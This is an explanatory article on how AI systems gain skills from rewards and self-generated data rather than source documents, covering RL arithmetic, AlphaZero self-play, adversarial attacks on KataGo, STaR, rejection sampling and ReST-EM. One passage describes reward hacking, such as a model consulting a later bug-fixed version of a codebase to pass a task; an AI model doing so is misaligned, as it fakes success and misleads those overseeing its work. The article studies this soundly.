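# Abilities that AI models learn from rewards and self-generated data, without source documents

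## How models learn from documents and how they learn from rewards

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets its abilities in two main ways. Developers first train it on enormous amounts of text from web pages, books and computer code until it is good at predicting how a passage continues. They then give it problems to attempt and strengthen whatever led to a correct result. The text exists before training starts, so a developer can list it, but the model produces the attempts during training. What, then, can anyone learn from a list of the training documents about a skill the model found by trial and error?

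### Lists of sources and what people infer from them

A *source-based inventory* is a list of the documents and datasets in a model's training data, used as a guide to what the model knows. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction to language models for researchers, gives one for Dolma, a training corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, makes up 85.3% of Dolma. *From Tokens To Agents* also draws the two conclusions that most people draw from such lists: a broad corpus gives a model broad knowledge, and users should expect unreliable answers and confident inventions where the corpus is thin, as it may be for a niche science or a language other than English. In their simplest form, these conclusions amount to the view that a model knows what is in its training text and nothing else.

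The documents a model was trained on are a rough guide to what it can and can't do, and researchers rely on them for this. The guide is imperfect even for a model with no other training, because training on a page may have no detectable effect, and models perform many tasks that no single document spells out. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) marks each model "yes", "no", "possibly" or "unknown" according to whether its pretraining data included the Manchester corpus, a set of transcribed conversations with small children. Disclosure laws now require developers to provide less detailed inventories of their training data.

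Most criticism of training-data inventories is that they are incomplete. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, points out that the size of a corpus does not show where its contents came from or in what proportions. Few developers release the whole corpus, so researchers have tried to infer its contents from the models. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 passages from an empty prompt, sorted them by subject, and used the mix of subjects as a proxy for a list of the model's training data. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) describes probes that identify individual documents in the training data of closed commercial models, but only those the model has memorised.

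All of that work would make the list more complete, but even a perfect list would not solve the problem of skills learned by trial and error. An inventory describes data, while a model's abilities have to be tested separately. *Commercial Intent in Human-AI Conversations* (2026), an audit of about 725,000 chatbot conversations, separates the two because a report on a model would require evaluating a particular version of it.

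### A text to copy, or a grade on an attempt

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from documents. At each position in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then raises the probability of the token that actually comes next by reducing the loss, −log p(next token | all previous tokens). For example, if the text is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.2, the loss at that position is about 1.6 (in natural logarithms). When the probability rises to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1. Repeating this over trillions of positions produces a *base model*, a language model that has been pretrained on text but not yet trained on rewards.

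In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model receives a task as a prompt, such as an algebra problem, and generates a complete attempt, which researchers call a *rollout*. A checker scores the rollout. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make rollouts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that sell them training tasks, describe the same loop of attempt, score and update.

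A *verifiable reward* is a score that comes from a mechanical check, such as whether an answer matches, a test passes or a proof is accepted. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) use a strict one for chess puzzles. The model gets 1 if every move it plays matches the solution and 0 otherwise. The solution comes from outside the model, but during RL the model receives information about it only through the checker's result for each move.

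Pretraining and RL are mathematically similar, since both act on the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. Pretraining increases log p(document) for every document alike. RL in its simplest form increases (R − b) × log p(rollout), where R is the rollout's reward and b is a baseline, usually an average of the rewards from other attempts. A rollout that beats the baseline becomes more probable, and one that falls short becomes less so. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, refines this scheme. The two stages differ in who wrote the text, and in how much and in which direction a training step changes its probability.

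A document gives the model the right token to copy at every position, while a reward only grades something the model has already produced. A score of 0 on a proof, for example, does not show which line was wrong or what should have replaced it. Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (RL), wrote in 1995 that an RL system has to try alternatives, compare the evaluations they receive, and select among them. A new skill therefore has to appear in the model's own attempts before a reward can strengthen it.

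In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that rewards supply far less information per token than pretraining does. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits of information, and late in pretraining, when the model can already guess most of what comes next, each token still supplies perhaps 3 bits. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most 1 bit per rollout, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At one success in a hundred, it supplies about 0.08 bits. Reasoning rollouts often run past 10,000 tokens, which leaves less than 0.0001 bits for each token generated. For tasks that need a million tokens, Ord puts the information per token at something like a millionth of what pretraining supplies.

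Those figures are ceilings, as Ord stresses, and a model may learn less in either stage. Partial credit would raise the ceiling for RL a little. Some bits are also more useful than others, since whether a program works matters more than the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Ord guesses that RL will produce great depth in the tasks that developers choose to train on, and little breadth outside them. If so, a list of the training tasks would be a fair guide to what RL had added. There is some evidence against this. Analysts at SemiAnalysis wrote in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 could work out where a photograph was taken, by zooming in and reasoning about the details, although nobody had explicitly trained it to do that. However, the analysts were outside OpenAI, and outsiders cannot check which tasks the company used.

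Developers train models on rewards, despite how poor a signal they are, partly because documents leave things out. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) illustrates this with an experiment that Stephane Ross carried out around 2009, as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. Ross recorded himself playing SuperTuxKart, an open-source racing game, and trained a neural network to press the buttons he had pressed in each situation. The network drove well for a few seconds, then drifted to the side and fell off the track. Ross was a good driver, so his recordings held few examples of a car near the edge, and the network had little to copy once it got there. Each mistake led to unfamiliar positions where another mistake was more likely.

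Written text has a similar gap. Textbook proofs seldom include the author's wrong turns, so a model that imitates these proofs gets little practice in noticing a wrong turn and going back. A model that makes its own attempts runs into its own errors and is rewarded when it recovers from them.

RL has become a large part of training, though public figures are poor. In June 2025 SemiAnalysis still described spending on it as generally small beside pretraining. By February 2026 there was at least one clear exception. Cursor, which makes programming tools, said in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that training its coding model after the pretraining stage used more computing power than pretraining itself. This is the company's own claim about one specialised model. In the same month, Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that more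 than half of the training work at Scale AI, which supplies data to several large developers, involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. That figure measures one supplier's workload, not the industry's split of computing power.

### What people still supply

A skill that no document teaches still depends on things people made. People defined the actions the model could take and their results, for example through the rules of a game or a simulated computer with files and programs on it. They also wrote the prompts, or at least the program that generates them, and built the checker.

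The tasks and software replicas that models practise on are expensive. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly priced a single task at $200 to $2,000. A replica of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the workplace chat program Slack. Tasks and replicas are training inputs, as documents are, so an inventory of inputs that lists only documents is incomplete.

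The checker needs particular scrutiny because the model learns whatever the checker rewards. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the intended work. For example, in a coding task built from the history of a real software project, a model can sometimes look up a later version in which the programmers have already fixed the bug. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality in a training task. A model can learn to cheat in this way without any document that shows it how.

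The largest input to RL for language models is the base model. Shen and colleagues explain that nobody starts RL from random weights because a language model has an enormous range of possible outputs, and a random one would almost never earn a reward. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model choosing at random would produce one particular ten-token answer about once in 10^50 attempts. Starting from scratch is easier in board games, where the legal moves are few and every game ends in a result, and DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play them without human examples. A better base model also helps. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the pretraining loss improved the model's performance after RL. So even a skill that emerged during RL may depend a good deal on the text used in pretraining.

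### Facts, procedures and habits

"What a model knows and can do" covers at least three sorts of thing, and the contribution of text is different for each.

A *fact* is a piece of information about the world, such as the date of a treaty or the name of a command in a programming language. Rewards are an impractical way to learn an arbitrary fact. If a model can only guess at a seven-digit telephone number, each attempt has a one in ten million chance of being right. At 128 rollouts per training step, the first reward would arrive after about 78,000 steps on average. A document that contains the number gives the model all seven digits at once.

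A *procedure* is a way of getting something done, such as long division, or substituting an answer back into an equation to check it. Trial and error works better here because the model can vary the steps of a procedure, and better versions earn rewards more often. Cursor gives an example from Composer 1.5. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and long programming jobs exceed that limit. During RL, whenever a rollout ran out of room, the developers had the model write a summary of its progress and continue from there. The base model's training text certainly included summaries, but RL also trained the model to summarise its own unfinished work well enough to resume it.

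A *habit* is a tendency in a model's behavior across many tasks, such as how long it reasons before answering or whether it exploits a faulty checker. Cursor trained Composer 1.5 to answer easy questions quickly and to keep working on hard ones. Cursor says it improved communication style and "effort calibration" in the later Composer 2.5, and that existing benchmarks do not capture these well.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* makes a similar division, attributing knowledge and "latent coding ability" to the additional pretraining, and stronger reasoning and accurate execution over many steps to RL. This is the developers' account of what each stage was for, and the word "latent" suggests that the division isn't strict. Documents can also teach procedures, as textbooks do with long division, and a model that uses the same software tool in thousands of rollouts may pick up facts about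 it. Still, as a working expectation, an inventory of documents should account best for the facts a model has learned, less well for its procedures, and least well for its habits, because the training text contains examples of almost every way of behaving and the rewards determine which one prevails.

### Telling a rare ability from an absent one

If a base model fails at a problem but succeeds after RL, the rewards may have created the ability, or they may have made the model reliable at something it could already do occasionally. A single attempt can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers let the model try many times and report *pass@k*, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves.

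For a single problem the arithmetic is short. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then it fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will almost certainly fail on a single attempt, but it has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99^256) of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If its success rate is exactly zero, pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, stays at zero for any k. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance of a success in 256 attempts is only about 23%, so 256 failures are weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

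Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, averaged over a set of problems. It can distinguish between models that have the same pass@1. If one model solves each problem in 10% of its attempts, and another always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, both have a pass@1 of 10%. With 256 attempts per problem, the first model reaches nearly 100%, while the second stays at 10%.

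The same arithmetic limits which tasks RL can train on. If every rollout for a prompt fails, they all receive the same score, so there is no better rollout to reinforce. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. One interviewee noted that tasks with an initial success rate of 0% can become learnable as the model trains on easier ones. A base model's pass@k of zero on a task therefore doesn't rule out the model learning it later through a well-chosen sequence of tasks.

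## AlphaZero: learning board games from the rules alone

Board games are the clearest case of skill learned without source documents. The best-known programs that learned this way trained on no human games, so an inventory based on source documents would list nothing for them. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described two of these programs: AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go, and AlphaZero, which used nearly the same method to learn chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Both started from random weights, practised only against themselves, and went on to win matches against the strongest earlier programs.

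Their predecessor, AlphaGo, first learned from human records to predict the moves of expert players, and DeepMind then improved it with RL. In March 2016, a version of it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues dropped the human games, partly because a program trained to copy experts may never get much better than they are.

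### The training loop

Both programs combine a neural network with a search. The network takes a board position and returns a list of probabilities, **p**, one for each possible move, and a number, v. The value of v estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Neither output is useful when the network's weights are random.

The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, then looks ahead from the current position. It runs hundreds of simulations, each of which follows one line of play. At every position along the line, the simulation picks the move with the highest value of

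Q + k × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N).

Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after that move. P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, "total visits" counts the tries of all moves from that position, and k is a constant. The second part of the formula is large for moves with a high P and a low N, so the search tries those moves early. As visits increase, the choice depends more on Q. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search averages the result into Q for each move on the way there. If the simulation reaches the end of a game, the search uses the result given by the rules instead of the network's evaluation.

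AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training, and AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600. The share of visits each move received forms a second list of probabilities, **π**, which is usually much better than **p** because it takes into account some of the moves' consequences.

The program draws a move from **π**, plays it, and repeats the procedure for the other side until the game is over. The rules then give the result, z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Each position from the game becomes a training example with two targets, **π** and z. Training adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce the loss

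l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises the network for misjudging who would win. The second, the sum over all moves of −π(move) × log p(move), pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The third is a small penalty on large weights, scaled by c, to keep the network from overfitting to its training games.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After 800 simulations, the search has visited them 200, 520 and 80 times, so **π** is 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10. The second term of the loss is then about 1.12, and it would fall to 0.86 if the network matched the search exactly. If the network's value was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. A training step raises the network's probability for the second move and its value for the position. The next search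 uses this slightly better network, so it produces slightly better targets, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

The second term is the same loss used in pretraining, but with the search's move probabilities as the target instead of the next token of a document. AlphaZero therefore learns largely by imitation, as a base model does, except that it imitates the output of its own search. This is also how it gets around the problem Ord describes, that rewards carry little information. The result of a chess game has three possible values, so it carries at most 1.6 bits, however long the game was, but the search adds a full set of target probabilities at every position. The game results are still essential because they tie the network's value estimates to winning and losing.

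A program that plays only itself could settle into a narrow style. To prevent this, DeepMind mixed random noise into the network's probabilities for the first move of each search, so that any legal move might be tried. In AlphaGo Zero, the noise had a weight of 25%.

### Scale and match results

The first AlphaGo Zero run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, took about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same algorithm but started from human games and hand-designed features, and it had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

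Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then applied one algorithm, with almost identical settings, to chess, shogi and Go. They trained a separate network for each game. The networks played 100-game matches against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, against Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, and against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

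| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (3-day) | 60 | – | 40 |

DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the training games, so nine hours of chess training amounts to about five years on a single chip. DeepMind also set the conditions of the chess match, with a fixed minute for each move and one gigabyte of memory for Stockfish's table of positions already examined. Still, AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games, while examining about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

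To compare self-play with learning from human games, Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves in a large collection of expert Go games. This network learned faster at first and remained better at predicting human professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

Some of AlphaGo Zero's playing strength came from search during play. With search, it scored 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means that the stronger side wins about 75% of the time. The same network scored 3,055 when it played its most probable move without any search, slightly below the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. A system's abilities therefore depend on how much computation it gets when it is used, as well as on its training.

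### What DeepMind supplied

"From the rules alone" is nearly accurate. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero received no opening book, table of piece values or examples of good play. DeepMind gave them the exact rules, which the search used to generate legal moves, recognise the end of a game and score it. The network's layout matched the grid of the board, and its general design came from image recognition. AlphaGo Zero, unlike AlphaZero, also used the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. For AlphaZero, DeepMind scaled the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game and stopped games that ran too long.

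The method worked for three games, but each trained network had a narrow skill. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi or chess cannot play Go well.

### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

The programs learned some things that people already knew. AlphaGo Zero found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favoured variations that had been unknown. It mastered ladders, a capturing pattern that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

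McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts inside the chess network. They took a concept, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, and computed the right answer for up to 100,000 positions from human games. They then fitted a linear formula, called a *probe*, to predict that answer from the output of one layer. If the probe works on new positions, the information is easy to read from that layer. They repeated this for every layer, at many stages of a million-step training run, and for many concepts, some taken from Stockfish's code and 116 that they wrote themselves.

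For many concepts, the probes did poorly on the raw board and on the untrained network, then improved sharply from around 32,000 training steps. To see which concepts mattered to the network's evaluation of a position, v, McGrath and colleagues also used the concepts to predict v. Material (the worth of the pieces on the board) and space began to matter after about 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter only after 8,000, and their weight grew substantially from 32,000 on. By 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those players commonly use. The network rapidly acquired most basic opening knowledge between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

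Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the paper's co-authors, reached similar conclusions by studying games between versions from different stages of training, before he had seen the other results. The version from 16,000 steps misjudged exchanges of pieces and lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000 steps. In Kramnik's view, the version from 64,000 steps differed from the 32,000-step version mainly in its understanding of king safety.

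These probes show that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. They also cover only concepts that people had already defined. McGrath and colleagues used an unsupervised method to find other patterns in the later layers, and most of these remain unexplained. The fit with Stockfish's measure of threats eventually got worse as AlphaZero became stronger.

AlphaZero's choice of first moves developed differently from that of human players. Nearly all early recorded games begin with the king's pawn moving two squares, and players widened their choice over the centuries. AlphaZero began with all 20 legal first moves about equally likely, then came to favour fewer of them. Separate training runs also differed in the moves they favoured. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two replies that experts now consider about equally good. After a million steps, two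 of four training runs gave one of these replies, the Berlin defence, a probability of about 90%. The other two gave it less than 8% and strongly favoured the alternative.

The four runs used the same rules and algorithm and no documents, and differed only in their random starting point. No inventory of what DeepMind supplied, however complete, would have shown which defence a given network would play.

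### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for chess ideas that AlphaZero had learned but people didn't know. They represented a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a chosen line of play and rejected ones. The researchers looked for the simplest direction along which the chosen line scored at least as high as the rejected ones at every step (or, for plans that avoid something, no higher).

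This produced many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on the best move in fewer than 20% of a concept's test positions, trained it on examples of the concept, and checked whether it improved on positions it had not seen. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from human grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

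Four grandmasters, all current or former world championship title holders, then worked through puzzles built from 13 of the surviving concepts. They first attempted a set unaided, then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles with no explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

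In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, where it provoked a pawn advance that weakened the black king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster chose. The weakness later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, with no immediate gain. The grandmaster called another idea from this concept "not natural".

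The study is small, and Schut and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. All four players received the lessons, so there is no comparison group to show how much practice alone would have helped. The second set of puzzles may have been easier. A "correct" answer meant AlphaZero's answer, and the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. The researchers raise this possibility themselves, but think players this strong are less likely to do that. The evidence that AlphaZero's concepts, learned without chess books, are useful to another program is stronger than the evidence that these grandmasters acquired them.

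### Losing positions that self-play missed

A program can still have serious weaknesses after playing millions of games against an ever-stronger opponent. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed that a real program can fall far short of that ideal. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which learned through AlphaZero-style self-play.

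Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. KataGo's weights stayed fixed, and the adversary could use KataGo's network during its search to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started from random weights, and a random player almost never beats a strong one, so the researchers first trained it against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to later ones as it improved.

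The first adversary, trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then repaired KataGo with a hand-written rule that forbade such passes, and trained a new adversary against the repaired version. The new adversary exploited a more serious weakness by luring KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then letting the adversary capture it. It won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo without search, and 95.7% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than any human. Against the unrepaired KataGo, the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

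Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, but its trick also worked on other superhuman Go programs. Human experts learned to use the trick without a computer's help.

Self-play probably missed the flaw because a strong program playing a copy of itself seldom reaches such positions, so it gets few chances to learn about them. Human demonstrations can leave similar gaps. Ross's racing network failed at the edge of a track because his recordings hardly covered it.

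Wang and colleagues report that the core weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained specifically to resist the attack, so the obvious repair, adding the adversary's games to the training data, may not be enough. Playing far better than any human on average therefore does not show that a program understands positions it has rarely met. The rules of Go do not show where those gaps are, and finding them took a separate training run.

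### Why games suit this method

Self-play can also work where the winning strategies are less familiar to people. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI had teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The agents went through six phases of strategy, each a response to the other team's last success. For instance, hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and seekers learned to use ramps to get over obstacles. Some strategies relied on features of the simulator that its designers had not known about.

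Board games are unusually easy to learn this way. Their rules are exact, so a search can work out the position that follows each move. The simulator is also perfect, because a practice game of chess has the same rules as a real one. A simulated robot, by contrast, may learn to depend on a quirk of the simulation that the real world lacks. Silver and colleagues say that their method applies most directly to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players can see everything.

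The third property is that the game has a clear winner. Human Go players score a game by agreeing which stones are as good as captured, so AlphaGo Zero needed a stricter convention that a computer can apply to any position. The first attack on KataGo depended on that convention. The adversary left stones in KataGo's territory that the strict rules counted as alive, so KataGo lost games in which it appeared to control most of the board.

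Playing against a copy of itself also keeps the difficulty right for the model. Two random players are evenly matched, so each wins about as often as the other, and the results are informative from the first game. Wang and colleagues had to arrange this by hand, giving their adversary a sequence of weaker opponents. An algebra problem has no opponent that improves at the same rate as the student, although Absolute Zero and some later systems imitate one by having a language model write its own problems.

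## STaR and rejection sampling: training on a model's own correct answers

Algebra problems often have known answers, which are enough to sort a language model's good attempts from its bad ones. The simplest way to use these answers is to have the model write solutions to thousands of problems, discard those with wrong final answers, and train the model on the rest as if they were ordinary documents. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", repeats this process.

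Language models often do better when they write out their reasoning, called a *rationale*, before answering. Most question sets contain only questions and answers. Paying people to write thousands of rationales is expensive, but STaR needs only about ten.

### One round of STaR

Zelikman and colleagues illustrate part of the method with a question from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge: "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?" The options are mouth, grocery cart, super market, fruit basket and fruit market.

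The model reads ten worked examples written by people, then the question, and writes a rationale and an answer. Suppose it reasons that fruit markets sell grapes and picks "fruit market". The correct answer is "grocery cart", so the program discards the attempt. If the model had picked "grocery cart", the program would have kept the whole rationale without anyone reading it.

When the model answers incorrectly, the program prompts it again with the right option marked as correct. Zelikman and colleagues call this step *rationalization*. The model now only has to explain how to reach a known answer, perhaps by reasoning that shoppers need something to hold their groceries before they pay, and that a cart does this. If the second attempt ends with the marked answer, the program keeps the rationale and deletes the hint, so the training example looks as though the model had solved the problem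 unaided.

Once the model has attempted all 9,741 training questions, the program fine-tunes it (trains it further) on the small set of kept rationales. The improved model then attempts the questions again, and the rounds continue until accuracy levels off. Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original base model to limit overfitting.

The model's rationales sometimes improved after STaR even on questions it had already answered correctly. One question asked what a man ordered to fix his car. Before STaR, the model ruled out selling things because the man wanted to keep his car, and concluded "machine part". After STaR, it wrote that machine parts are used to fix cars.

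STaR is close to RL. If the baseline b in the RL formula (R − b) × log p(rollout) is zero, and R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong attempts drop out and training raises the probability of the right ones. STaR only approximates this, because it takes one attempt at each question, close to the model's most probable one, and trains on the same batch for many steps.

### The results of 2022

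The base model was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Zelikman and colleagues tested it on CommonsenseQA and on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems.

| Model and training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, shown examples, answers directly | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| GPT-J, shown examples, writes a rationale first | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
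| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-3 (30 times larger), fine-tuned on answers alone | 73.0% | – |

The most useful comparison is with GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone, because it had the same questions and answer key. STaR scored 12.5 points higher on CommonsenseQA because it also trained on rationales, nearly all of which the model wrote itself. The ten human examples still mattered a good deal. When Zelikman and colleagues left them out of the prompts during fine-tuning, STaR without hints scored 60.9%, barely better than training on answers alone.

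The GSM8K scores are now only of historical interest. Within a year and a half, other researchers reached 55% on the benchmark by using a similar method with larger and better base models.

### Sampling a hundred solutions

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, dropped the hints and sampled far more attempts. They first fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on GSM8K's human-written solutions, then had each model write 100 solutions to every training question. A program rejected solutions with wrong answers or faulty arithmetic, which is why the method is called *rejection sampling fine-tuning*, often shortened to rejection fine-tuning. From the remaining solutions, the program kept one for each distinct list of equations. The researchers then fine-tuned the base model on the human-written solutions and the solutions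 the program kept.

Accuracy rose by about 5 to 6 points for the four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, including a rise from 35.9% to 41.7% for the smallest. The 33-billion-parameter model did not improve (54.6% before and 54.5% after). It answered the average training question correctly in nearly 89 of 100 attempts, but those correct attempts contained fewer than three distinct solutions, while the smaller models produced more than five. Keeping duplicate solutions made little difference to accuracy, so the number of distinct solutions seems to have mattered more than the amount of text.

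More sampling brought diminishing returns. The smallest model produced 3.94 distinct solutions per question in fifty attempts and 5.25 in a hundred. Pooling the solutions of four models gave nearly 13 per question, and training on them raised the smallest model's accuracy to about 49%. The pooled solutions also helped the 33-billion-parameter model, which had not improved from training on its own solutions.

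### ReST-EM and expectation-maximization

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, repeated the sampling over several rounds on harder problems, using Google's PaLM 2 models. Their method, ReST-EM, alternates between two steps. In the Generate step, the model writes many solutions and a checker removes the wrong ones. The Improve step then fine-tunes the base model on the solutions that remain.

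These two steps match a standard statistical procedure called expectation-maximization (EM). Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model writes solution y to problem x, and let r(x, y) be 1 if the solution passes the check and 0 if it fails. The aim is to increase the log of the model's chance of success,

log Σ p(y | x) r(x, y),

where the sum runs over all possible solutions. There are far too many to list. EM therefore brings in a second distribution over solutions, q, and works with a lower bound:

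log Σ p(y | x) r(x, y) ≥ Σ q(y) log [p(y | x) r(x, y) / q(y)].

The E-step holds the model fixed and chooses the q that maximizes the bound. That q is proportional to r(x, y) × p(y | x), which is the model's distribution with the wrong solutions removed and the rest scaled up. Sampling solutions from the model and discarding the wrong ones draws from exactly this distribution. The M-step holds q fixed and adjusts the weights to increase Σ q(y) log p(y | x), which is the pretraining objective applied to the correct solutions. If both steps are exact, the chance of success on the training problems can't go down.

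For example, suppose a model writes correct solution A 20% of the time, correct solution B 5% of the time, and wrong solutions otherwise. After filtering, A makes up 80% of the training data and B makes up 20%. A model that matched this data perfectly would always be right. However, it would still write A four times as often as B, even if B is better reasoning, and it would still never write a correct solution C that started with a probability of zero.

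Singh and colleagues used 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH training set and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. The model wrote 32 solutions to each MATH problem and 64 to each APPS problem, and the researchers kept at most ten per problem so that easy problems would not dominate. Accuracy on new MATH problems rose by 5.9 points for the smaller model and 6.3 for the larger one. On APPS, it rose by 5.6 and 6.4 points, respectively. Unlike Yuan and colleagues, they found that the larger model gained more, perhaps because these problems were hard enough that it still had room to improve.

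Accuracy on the training problems kept climbing with every round, but most of the improvement on new MATH problems came in the first. On APPS, the second round made the model worse at new problems, probably because it had overfitted to a small training set. Repeating the loop still helped somewhat on MATH, where three rounds took the larger model to 41.9%, compared with 40.3% for one round with three times as many solutions.

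Singh and colleagues also compared training on human solutions with training on the model's own. They fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 MATH questions, once with one human solution per question and once with one randomly chosen correct model solution. The model improved more when trained on its own solutions. The researchers suggest that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would already write.

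### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain how a model can improve by learning from its own responses, even without an answer key. A model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but finding its most probable response may require an impractical search. *Sharpening* means training the model to directly produce responses to which it already assigns high probability. This adds no new information, but reduces the computation needed to use what the model already has.

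Suppose a model starts a response with "A" 60% of the time, then splits evenly between five continuations, so each complete response has a probability of 12%. It starts with "B" 40% of the time and then nearly always continues the same way, so that response has a probability of 36%. Picking the most likely token at each step produces a response that starts with "A", even though the most likely complete response starts with "B". A sharpened model would give that "B" response almost every time.

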